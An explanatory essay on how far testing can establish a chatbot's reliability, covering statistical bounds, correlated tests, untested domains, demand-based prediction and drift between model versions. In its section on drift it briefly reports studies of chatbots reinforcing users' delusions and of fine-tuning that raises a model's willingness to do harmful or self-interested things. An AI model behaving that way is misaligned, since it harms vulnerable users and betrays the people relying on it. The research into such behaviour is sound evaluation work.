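One statistical model describes test results with two numbers, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures cluster. When λ is 1, either every test fails or none does, so a system with a 1% failure rate has a 99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

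This extreme case represents ordinary ways a test can go wrong. The questions might all happen to be easy, the program that generates them might never produce hard ones, or the marking might miss errors. In each case, the tester would see a clean sample no matter how long it was.

The tester from the earlier example is 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1% and wants to show that it is at most 1%. Here she also thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests are correlated in this way. The middle column below shows her worst-case confidence. The last column shows what it would be if she were instead 50% confident that the system never fails.

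| Clean tests | Tests certainly independent | 1% suspicion of correlation | Same suspicion, but the system may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| 600 | 99.6% | 96% | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 98% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 87% | 98% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 25% | 98% |

If we suspect that the test may be faulty, confidence in the system peaks at about 600 clean tests and then falls. In the worst case, a good system fails 0.1% of the time and has less than a 1% chance of passing 5,000 independent tests. A faulty test that never catches errors would produce the same clean result almost every time, so it becomes the better explanation. If the system might be perfect, a long clean run is unsurprising, and confidence levels off at 98% instead of falling. It stays there because no number of clean tests can distinguish a perfect system from a test that can't detect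 failures.

Even a slight doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, they can be 99% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 10.

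A few early failures can help, since they show that the test can detect failures. They also rule out perfect correlation, so a long run of later successes can raise confidence towards certainty, although this may take a very large number of tests. Chatbot testers can get some of this benefit without waiting for the chatbot to fail. They can mix answers they know to be wrong into those they send for marking and see whether the markers catch them, though this would not show whether the questions were too easy.

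### Is the worst case a fair demand?

The case for conservative inference is strongest when tests produce few failures or none. People with different priors reach similar conclusions when there are many failures, but with a clean sample the prior largely determines the result. Zhao and colleagues warn that convenient priors add unjustified assumptions. A tester with a uniform prior starts with 1% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. A conservative tester, who uses a worst-case prior, starts with a more favourable opinion of the system because they have 1% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. After 298 clean tests, the first tester is 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, and the conservative tester is only 13% confident.

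The worst-case prior implies that the chatbot's failure rate is either exactly 0.1% or slightly above 1%, with nothing in between, and a critic could object that nobody believes this. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, accept that such priors don't represent an assessor's actual beliefs. They treat the constraints as the assessor's beliefs, and the worst-case prior as a cautious interpretation that those constraints allow.

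They also observe that this caution is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the claim. Suppose θ = 0.5, ε = 0.1%, and 299 tests have all come back clean. The worst prior for the 1% claim then gives a 70% chance that the next 299 answers will all be right. Their formula for predicting future success gives only 61%, because the most damaging alternative for that prediction is a failure rate of about 0.4%. Someone who used the first prior for both purposes would be too optimistic about future answers.

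The method can also be too strict to be useful. If the tester's prior confidence is about the same bound she wants to establish, so that ε equals *b*, clean tests don't change her confidence, because the worst prior puts all its weight at the boundary, where good and bad systems are almost equally likely to pass. A tester who is 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 1% would still be 50% confident after a million clean tests, which clearly understates what she has learned.

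The bottom row of the earlier table, where θ is zero, looks like scepticism for the same reason. If the tester has no grounds for ruling out any prior, they must include one that assigns all its probability to a failure rate just above 1%, and no evidence can change that prior. The zero therefore doesn't show that the chatbot is unreliable, or even that the sample is worthless.

Conservative inference can reach high confidence after a finite number of clean tests, whereas a sceptic would find no finite number sufficient, whatever the starting point. Each tenfold reduction in the prior confidence, θ, adds only about 254 tests. Even a tester who started with a prior confidence of one in a million would reach 95% after 1,852 clean tests. The method requires some reason to think that the system might be very good, but a weak reason is enough if the tests are independent.

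This demand seems fair for a developer deciding whether to release a system that could kill people. It seems excessive for someone choosing a chatbot to suggest recipes, who can reasonably spread her doubts over a range of failure rates instead of assigning them all to the worst one. In both cases, a few hundred more tests can overcome a low θ, but a 1% suspicion that the test can't detect failures keeps confidence below a fixed limit, however many tests come back clean.

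### Very high reliability

Engineers ran into the practical limits of testing long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours isn't excessive, since it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But before a tester who starts from ignorance can conclude that a system has an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure, she must observe a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years. If she is willing to test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, she must already believe that almost completely before she starts.

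*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

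Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command-and-control system whose developers corrected a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long clean run can show that it hasn't.

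Another proposed shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that testers can't establish independence at that level. They imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would almost never fail together, but these do so once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably not see a joint failure.

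Experiments have also found that versions of a program don't fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same objection applies to trusting the majority answer from three chatbots.

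Regulators have responded by relying less on testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe certification guidelines for aircraft software that prescribe good development practice instead of a numerical target for software errors, because available methods could not show with enough confidence that a target had been met. British nuclear guidelines assumed that safety software could never be better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so designers had to provide other protection. The international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

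Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in one respect. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that rarely receives an input and processes each one quickly. For example, a system that takes a tenth of a second per test but receives one real input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet their standard. A chatbot's developer can likewise get through three million questions quickly by running thousands of copies at once.

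The difficulty is marking the answers, a burden Butler and Finelli also mention. At five minutes per answer, one expert would need about 125 working years to mark three million. An AI grader is faster, but the errors it misses weaken the bound. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers, three million accepted answers support an upper bound of 2.5 failures in a million, and only if the 60% estimate is accurate.

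Misbehaviour in language models can be rare enough for these numbers to matter. GPT-5.4 misused its browser as a calculator in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, while Williams and colleagues had predicted 1.7. A random sample would have needed about 8,500 replies, all clean, to rule out a rate as high as the actual one, and about 176,000 to rule out one as high as the predicted rate.

A heavily used system soon handles more messages than even a very large test covers. If ChatGPT had passed three million independent tests drawn from its users' messages, the uniform prior would give even odds of a failure within the next three million replies. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so it would send that many replies in about 100 seconds. The tests also could not rule out a failure rate of one in a million, which would mean about 2,600 wrong replies a day.

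## From tested domains to untested ones

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the range of questions the testers sampled from. The 300 questions in the example covered European history, school chemistry and one country's income tax, so at best they support a claim about those three subjects. The ferret's owner is asking about a fourth, veterinary medicine, and more correct answers about history won't help her unless success in history is a sign of success there.

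### The objection from variety

In 1994, Fricker raised one of the standard objections to global reductionism, that testimony is too mixed to be judged reliable or unreliable as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a group of friends who are very reliable about what music they like and much less reliable about politics. Lackey applies the same point to samples by comparing reports about ancient Greece with reports about the next room. Michaelian (2008), in *Testimony as a Natural Kind*, quotes Fricker's later claim that "tellings-in-general are a rag-bag category", in which different people are reliable on different topics.

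Fricker was writing about a class of reports from billions of speakers, whereas a chatbot is one source. A single speaker's success on one subject can be good evidence of her reliability on others, because it may show that she is careful or admits when she doesn't know. But one speaker's reliability can also vary by subject, like that of the mechanic who is right about cars and wildly wrong about directions.

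The case for treating a chatbot as unified is that one network, shaped by one training process, produces all its answers. If training had made it answer confidently only when it had good information, a sample from any subject would be evidence of that habit. The case against starts from the training text, which gave the network much more to learn from about income tax than about ferrets with kidney disease.

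Research on how language models work internally gives another reason for doubt. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, which may support, duplicate or override one another. They cite a study in which researchers searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, twenty times for the smallest set of internal connections that could perform a given task. The searches found several sets with little in common, and no single connection was indispensable.

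Queloz and Beckmann contrast this with people. Someone who can explain how a disease works can usually also diagnose it and predict its course, so we infer one ability from another. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain also does many things at once, but in people these abilities occur together often enough for the inference to work. In a language model, the mechanism behind a good explanation may have little to do with the one behind a diagnosis. Much of the evidence they cite comes from small or older models, so it doesn't show how uneven the newest chatbots' abilities are, but it does undermine the assumption that a network must be equally competent at everything it does.

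### The share of use that nobody sampled

Testers can still say something about overall reliability without assuming that domains are alike. Suppose the kinds of question they sampled have a combined failure rate of at most *b*, and a share δ of use consists of kinds they never sampled. The worst possibility is that the system gets every question of the unsampled kinds wrong. The overall failure rate is therefore at most

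*b*(1 − δ) + δ.

If *b* is 1% and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%.

| Share of use never sampled (δ) | Bound if *b* = 1% | Bound if *b* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Further testing of the same kinds of question lowers *b*, but the bound cannot fall below δ. Ten times as many clean tests would reduce the bound from 5.95% to only 5.1%. Testers who want to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy for the whole range must therefore leave less than 0.1% of use untested, however well the system does on the rest.

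Estimating δ takes much less work than estimating a failure rate, because testers only have to sort messages by kind and don't need to know the right answers. If they draw 299 real messages at random and all of them belong to kinds already sampled, they can be 95% confident that δ is at most 1%. They can also draw the test questions from real messages, as Williams and colleagues did, so that δ covers only what the pool of messages leaves out.

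Neither method helps the ferret's owner much, because the bound applies to the average error rate over all use. If the checks included no questions of her kind, the error rate on those questions could be as high as 100%.

Even a weak assumption of similarity would greatly lower the bounds. Suppose testers had good reason to believe that the system fails on at most 5% of questions of the unsampled kinds, five times the 1% bound for the sampled ones. The overall bound would then be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%, and the owner could expect a failure rate of no more than 5% on questions like hers.

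Results from the tested domains give some evidence about the untested ones. If testers measured 50 domains and found failure rates between 0.5% and 1.5% in all of them, they would be surprised to find 40% in the next. If the 50 rates ranged from zero to 40%, they would have little idea what to expect. But this reasoning assumes that the next domain could just as easily have been among the 50. Testers tend to choose domains with textbooks, examinations and available experts, and a model's training text probably covers those domains well too. Where such material is scarce, testers are less likely to test the model, and it may fail more often because it had less to learn from.

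### Testimony as a natural kind

Some generalisations need very few examples. A chemist who measures the melting point of a few pure samples of a metal can state its melting point everywhere. The philosopher Frederick Schmitt suggested that a similar inference might work for testimony if there were a necessary connection between making a report and its probably being true. Michaelian develops this suggestion into a defence of global reductionism. He accepts that nobody can check enough reports to establish the reliability of testimony by counting how many match the facts, but argues that this counting is unnecessary.

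His argument has four steps:

1. A natural kind is a group whose members share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. This account comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd.
2. Testimony is probably such a kind. Its members are assertions that convey what someone claims to have observed, and they are usually honest and accurate.
3. The mechanism is a human disposition to speak honestly, much as Reid proposed, except that Michaelian credits natural selection where Reid credited God.
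4. Even a small sample of a natural kind is likely to reflect the properties that belong to its cluster. A few matches between reports and facts can therefore support the conclusion that testimony is generally reliable.

The fourth step relies on Hilary Kornblith's defence of the "law of small numbers". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used this phrase for people's mistaken tendency to assume that a small sample is sure to resemble the population. Kornblith replied that the tendency serves people well in a world of natural kinds, because they mostly rely on it where members of a kind are similar enough for a small sample to be representative.

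Michaelian supports the third step with research on animal signals. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal to manipulate others, which gives little reason to expect honesty. They later revised this view to account for the receivers' interests. Animals that often act on false signals tend to leave fewer offspring, so a system of signals can last only if most of them are accurate. Michaelian thinks the same pressure shaped human speech.

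The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that communication also has to benefit speakers, who sometimes gain by misleading others. Michaelian answers that a disposition to honesty can survive occasional exceptions, and that listeners can usually punish liars or get their information from someone else. Gossip, which he mentions in a note, is a harder case for him. On one theory, gossip lasts because it strengthens or changes social bonds, a benefit that doesn't obviously depend on its truth. Michaelian replies that nobody had proposed a similar theory for testimony as a whole.

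#### The externalist premise

The argument also depends on *externalism*, here the view that a reliable inference can justify a belief even if the person making it doesn't know that it is reliable. Michaelian says that only an externalist can use his strategy. On this view, someone who checks a few reports and concludes that testimony is reliable is justified if testimony is a natural kind with accuracy in its cluster, even if she doesn't know that it is. An internalist would presumably require her to know it.

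This premise matters to testers. Suppose two laboratories each check 300 answers from a different chatbot and find no errors. One chatbot has a common mechanism that makes its answers accurate on every subject, while the other has only learned the tested subjects well. An externalist could say that only the first laboratory is justified in trusting its chatbot beyond the tested subjects. But the laboratories have the same evidence, and neither can tell which position it is in. To decide whether to release its chatbot, each laboratory needs evidence of the mechanism itself, which would be a prior general check of the kind it lacked at the start.

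Michaelian also limits his conclusion that testimony is reliable to everyday reports, such as directions, accounts of an accident or the latest cricket score. On such matters, an honest speaker is usually right because most people are competent observers. He answers Fricker's rag-bag objection by conceding that honesty doesn't ensure accuracy on subjects where few speakers are competent. He has no decisive argument that even everyday testimony is generally accurate, though he thinks the claim fits ordinary experience. His theory also allows for a speaker who is mostly wrong, because a member of a natural kind may lack some of the kind's usual properties.

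Even if Michaelian is right about people, his theory doesn't directly support a chatbot's answer about veterinary drugs, because the chatbot didn't inherit a disposition that evolved in human speakers and the question calls for specialist knowledge.

#### Is there a similar mechanism in AI systems?

Competition between chatbots is perhaps the closest parallel to natural selection. Users may abandon a chatbot that often misleads them, and developers correct errors that users report. But this pressure, like everyday checking, helps correct only the mistakes that people notice. Users may also keep returning to a chatbot because they enjoy its company, which resembles the theory about gossip. Training on human ratings has a similar weakness because it rewards answers that raters accept, and raters can't recognise every mistake.

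Looking inside the network is more promising. Queloz and Beckmann describe a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, that comes close to what Michaelian's argument depends on. The model uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is eight months after June, it treats June as 6 and adds 8 to get 14. Later parts of the network convert 14 into February.

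A tester who knew about this mechanism could learn a lot from a few questions. Because the model uses the same adding mechanism for months and weekdays, correct answers about months would be evidence that the adding step works for both. She would still have to check that the model converts weekdays into numbers correctly and that other mechanisms don't override the result. Without the internal evidence, correct answers about months could have come from a separate memorised table for months, which would not help with weekdays.

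Different models can reach the same right answer in different ways. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two partial methods. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other finds that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. A sample of correct sums would not show which method a model used or how reliable that method would be for longer numbers.

Medicine offers fewer such shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and asked which other symptom to look for. Its top answer, visual disturbances, was a good one. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had reached this answer through a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed that representation, the top answer changed to decreased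 appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts.

This is good evidence that the model connected the symptoms through the right disease and wasn't just repeating words that often occur together. But Queloz and Beckmann think it supports trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because the connections are specific to preeclampsia. Knowledge of one disease is much less useful for another, whereas a mechanism for addition can handle numbers the model has never seen together. Explaining the model's success with preeclampsia would therefore give the ferret's owner little reason for confidence.

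### Predicting success from a task's demands

Another approach is to classify questions by the abilities they require instead of by subject. If two questions from unrelated subjects need the same kinds of reasoning and a similar amount of knowledge, success on one might predict success on the other. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* later published the study.

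They wrote instructions for rating a question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five concern broad branches of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top rating that covers level 5 and above. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth scale records how hard an answer is to guess, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck.

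A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a predictor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings alone.

In three increasingly difficult tests, the predictors had to predict results on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of their training, and on entire benchmarks left out of it. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a predictor scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The averages give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly.

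| What was new to the predictor | Average, using demand ratings | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Average, using the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The last column shows a predictor that used a numerical summary of the words in each question. It did nearly as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but no better than guessing on new benchmarks. A stronger predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions, also did worse than the demand ratings there, scoring 0.69. Demand ratings carried over to new material better than wording did, so they capture a similarity between domains that a tester might miss by comparing only the wording of questions.

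This is the best evidence here that testers can sometimes learn about an untested domain from tested ones. But it concerns only ranking, and the ranking was worse for the stronger model. For o1, a failure outranked a success about 29% of the time on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their collection of 63 tasks, which doesn't cover every combination of demands and has too few very hard questions for the best models. They expect predictions for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar tasks once the training questions cover the combinations efficiently, but have not yet shown this. *Scales++* (2025) already uses such ratings to choose small sets of test questions, which might help testers cover more combinations at a given cost.

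The predicted probabilities were fairly accurate on average. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the predictions by estimated chance of success, the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and nearly 4 on new benchmarks. An error of 4 points is small when choosing between a model that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time, but far too large when trying to show that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time.

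Microsoft helped develop the method, and its account, *ADeLe*, gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure closely matches the 2025 preprint's AUROC for those two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. On new benchmarks, the AUROC is 0.83 and 0.82. If the 88% is an AUROC, it isn't the percentage of predictions that were right. Predicting success every time would have been right for 71% of GPT-4o's answers.

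#### Reasoning and knowledge

The results partly support both sides of the argument about unity. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding what other people think. An improvement in reasoning may therefore help in many subjects at once. Zhou and colleagues urge caution about the result for understanding people, which rests on only about 300 questions.

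Knowledge, by contrast, depended mostly on a model's size. Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones reasoned well but knew less, so a tester who found such a model excellent at logic puzzles could easily overestimate what it knew about medicine. Of the ratings for all 18 demands, the one for knowledge of the social sciences was the least useful for predicting whether a model would succeed.

Whether the chatbot answers the ferret owner's question correctly depends mostly on what it knows. The five knowledge scales cover fields as broad as the natural sciences, so her question might get much the same ratings as one about a dog. The two could still differ on the scale for unusual questions, since fewer people ask about ferrets. But if all the ratings were the same, the method would predict the same chance of success for both questions, even if the chatbot knew the right dose for dogs and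 had never come across one for ferrets.

A high ability score doesn't guarantee reliability either. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should fail about half the level 4 questions that mainly test logic. Testers who want a much lower failure rate have to look at easier questions, and assume that nothing the scales leave out causes the model to fail at those.

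### Where difficulty misleads

Testers can't safely check only the hardest questions in each subject and infer that an AI system will succeed on the rest. People usually assume that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one of the same kind, but this may not hold for AI systems. Zhou and colleagues observe that language models could solve very challenging college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of their co-authors, gives another example: systems that handle advanced mathematics may struggle to play Pokémon.

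Those observations date from 2025 or earlier, and the particular failures may have disappeared since, but newer systems are still uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on METR's longest tasks than on some shorter ones. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent model in Vardi and Sedoc's trial, changed a quarter of its recommendations when the researchers only repeated or rephrased the question. Microsoft reports that newer models generally outperform older ones, but not on every ability.

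Some apparent unevenness comes from the tests. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second demands much more. Zhou and colleagues describe how a test can make simple work look difficult by combining many small tasks. A model that gets each addition right 98% of the time will get all ten in a set right only about 82% of the time. A tester who saw only the 82% might wrongly conclude that the model was poor at addition.

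Demand ratings can account for differences like these, which makes the remaining failures easier to interpret, but testers still have to check easy questions directly. Success at level 4 predicts success at level 2 only on average, and a user with a simple but important question needs to know about the exceptions.

Uneven competence would be less dangerous if a system could signal where its competence ended. Scale Labs compared AI models with human experts on SciPredict, a benchmark for predicting the results of scientific experiments. The leading models were about as accurate as the experts overall. But the experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they judged answerable without doing the experiment, and only about 5% of the time on those they judged unanswerable without it. The models showed no comparable ability to tell which of their predictions were reliable. If the chatbot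 has the same weakness, the ferret's owner can't take its confident tone as a sign that its knowledge of dogs extends to ferrets.

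## From the time of testing to later use

Even a sample that covered every domain would contain only answers the chatbot had already given. The ferret's owner asks her question after the test, perhaps months after it. To apply the result to her answer, she has to assume that nothing important has changed in the meantime. Four things can change:

- **The system.** Developers retrain or replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools.
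- **The inputs.** People begin asking about new subjects, or different people begin asking.
- **The facts.** A right answer becomes wrong, as "Keir Starmer" did in July 2026 for anyone asking who was Britain's prime minister.
- **The users' reliance.** People who used to check the chatbot's answers stop checking, or start using it for decisions where a mistake costs more.

Using a fixed model version keeps the model the same, but the system can still change if the software, settings or tools around the model do. The facts can change too, and a fixed version can make this more damaging because the model isn't updated to reflect them. Suppose a chatbot without web search gets 1% of questions wrong when tested, and 3% of its right answers go out of date each year. Its failure rate will be about 4% after one year and 7% after two, even though its answers stay the same. A search tool would help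 it keep up, but its answers would then depend on web pages that can change.

When people rely more on a system, its failure rate stays the same, but they may act on more of its errors. If the ferret's owner used to check half of the chatbot's answers with a vet and now checks none, she will act on twice as many wrong ones. A test result that justified using the chatbot with those checks may not justify using it without them.

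Hume raised a more general problem. Reasoning from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past, and past experience can't support that assumption without circularity. This applies equally to thermometers and sunrises, but most people set it aside because they have no particular reason to expect the sun to behave differently tomorrow. Chatbot testers do have particular reasons to expect change, since they know that the developer plans updates, that elections change governments and that users change their habits. Even if they solved Hume's problem, they would still have to find out whether any of these changes had made last month's test out of date.

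### Measured changes in deployed models

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They gave each version 500 primes and 500 composite numbers and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 worked through the problem step by step, as instructed, but the June version usually gave only the answer.

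The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that it correctly classified about 99.8% of the composite numbers and 2.4% of the primes. A tester who used only composite numbers would have reported near-perfect accuracy, but a user who then switched to primes would have found the model almost always wrong. The change in the system also made its accuracy depend far more on which numbers it was given.

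Those models are long out of date, but later releases have also brought large changes in both directions. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 changes in benchmark scores between adjacent generations of open models. Scores moved by 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points in a simulation of chance variation. The simulation did not account for both generations answering the same questions, so the study presents this comparison as a description, not a formal test. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 cases, so users could not safely assume that a new generation would be at least as good as the last.

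Users can at least see when a new generation arrives, but a model can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a large change of this kind in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used 14 opening prompts involving conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience, and had another model play the user for 20 turns. In August 2025, a version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI offers to programmers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, which one of the co-authors created, so a difference in procedure might explain some of the change. But ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both rounds, which suggests that ChatGPT-5 itself had changed.

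That name ended in "latest", so the version behind it could change. A dated version should stay the same, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change in a dated version of GPT-4o, which was used to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. The effect under study averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were identical and concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. However, this is a single case, and a fault in the measuring software could also produce eight exact zeros.

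Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports a small drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 while the model name stayed the same. Over seven weeks, a measure of the model's tendency to favour the first option listed changed by 0.091, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible tendency. The least stable part was how much the model reasoned when the amount was left up to it. Huang therefore treats the date of a test as part of the description of the system.

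*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' scores for the same items from day to day before the American midterm elections. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than within a single day. The researchers caution that the approaching elections may have amplified the drift. If the chatbots were drawing on fresh news, their scores may have changed because of events rather than changes in the models.

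Some apparent drift may be due to chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But models often answer the same request differently, so one failure is weak evidence that anything changed.

### When evidence carries over to the next version

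Old test results should carry over almost completely when a developer copies a model to another server with the same software and settings, but they may not carry over at all if the developer retrains it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that changing a model's parameters can change its behaviour anywhere, not only on the task that prompted the change. He cites research in which fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) weakened a model's safety training even though the examples were harmless.

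Testers can estimate a new version's failure rate from the old version's by putting the same randomly chosen questions to both. The new rate equals the old one, plus the share of questions that only the new version gets wrong, minus the share that only the old version gets wrong. To measure the change, experts need to mark only the questions on which the two versions give different answers, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong.

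Suppose the two versions give different answers to 60 of 3,000 questions. Experts find that the new version corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 10, while in the other 25 cases both answers were acceptable or both were wrong. The overall failure rate has fallen by 15 in 3,000, or half a percentage point. But if eight of the new mistakes and none of the corrections are among the 100 questions about animal medicines, the failure rate for those questions has risen by 8 percentage points.

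A comparison between the old and new versions can miss mistakes that an update introduced. If the old version passed 299 tests, supporting a bound of 1% on its failure rate, and a comparison on another 299 questions reveals no new mistakes, the update could still have introduced mistakes on up to 1% of questions. The new version's failure rate could therefore be as high as 2%. Each of the two 1% bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so testers can be only 90% confident in the 2% bound. Repeating this after every update would keep raising the bound and lowering the confidence, so testers eventually need a new full test.

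*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of questions and on a fresh set that reflects changed use. The permanent set makes versions comparable, and the fresh set can reveal problems with new kinds of input. The framework also measures how often two versions respond in different ways, for example when one answers and the other declines. This takes little work because it needs no answer key, but it misses any update that replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so *RADE* also recommends marking answers for correctness.

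#### What a comparison must show

A difference between two versions is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same version. Kaplan calls comparing two runs of the same version a *null test*. He notes that Chen and colleagues did something similar and found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. In the example above, the versions differed on 2% of questions. If two runs of the old version also differed on 2%, the number of differences alone would not be evidence of a change.

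Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, those rates amount to four misaligned answers from one and nine from the other. If both versions were equally likely to give misaligned answers, a total of 13 would split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time.

His method has three further parts. Testers alter a model by known amounts to see how small a change their test can detect. They measure how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the grader. When they find no change, they state how large a change they could have missed.

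Kaplan tried the method on two small open models, training them on medical advice in which he varied the share of subtly harmful examples. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer who compared versions only with reasoning on could have approved an update that misbehaved for customers who turned reasoning off to save money. An overall score would also have hidden the problem, because the changes were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

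These experiments measured willingness to do harmful or self-interested things, not factual accuracy, and Kaplan caused the changes deliberately. But they show why a comparison must cover the settings people use and report its results by category.

AI graders are better suited to comparing failure rates than to measuring a single one. The earlier grader accepted 60% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, the rate measured with that grader would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, correctly showing that failures have tripled. The comparison fails if the new mistakes are mostly ones that the grader also makes.

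### Checking while the system is in use

Comparing versions can't reveal changes in the facts or in users' questions. To detect those, someone has to keep checking current outputs:

1. State the claim, such as "the failure rate is at most 1%", and a higher rate that would matter, such as 3%.
2. Draw outputs at random from current use.
3. Mark each one against the facts as they stood when the system answered.
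4. Update a running score after each result.
5. If the score reaches a level chosen in advance, restrict or withdraw the system and look for the cause.

Suppose the tester is checking a claimed failure rate of 1% against an alternative of 3%. The score starts at 1. She multiplies it by 3 after each failure, because a failure is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%. After each success, she multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, because a success is slightly less likely at 3%. She raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

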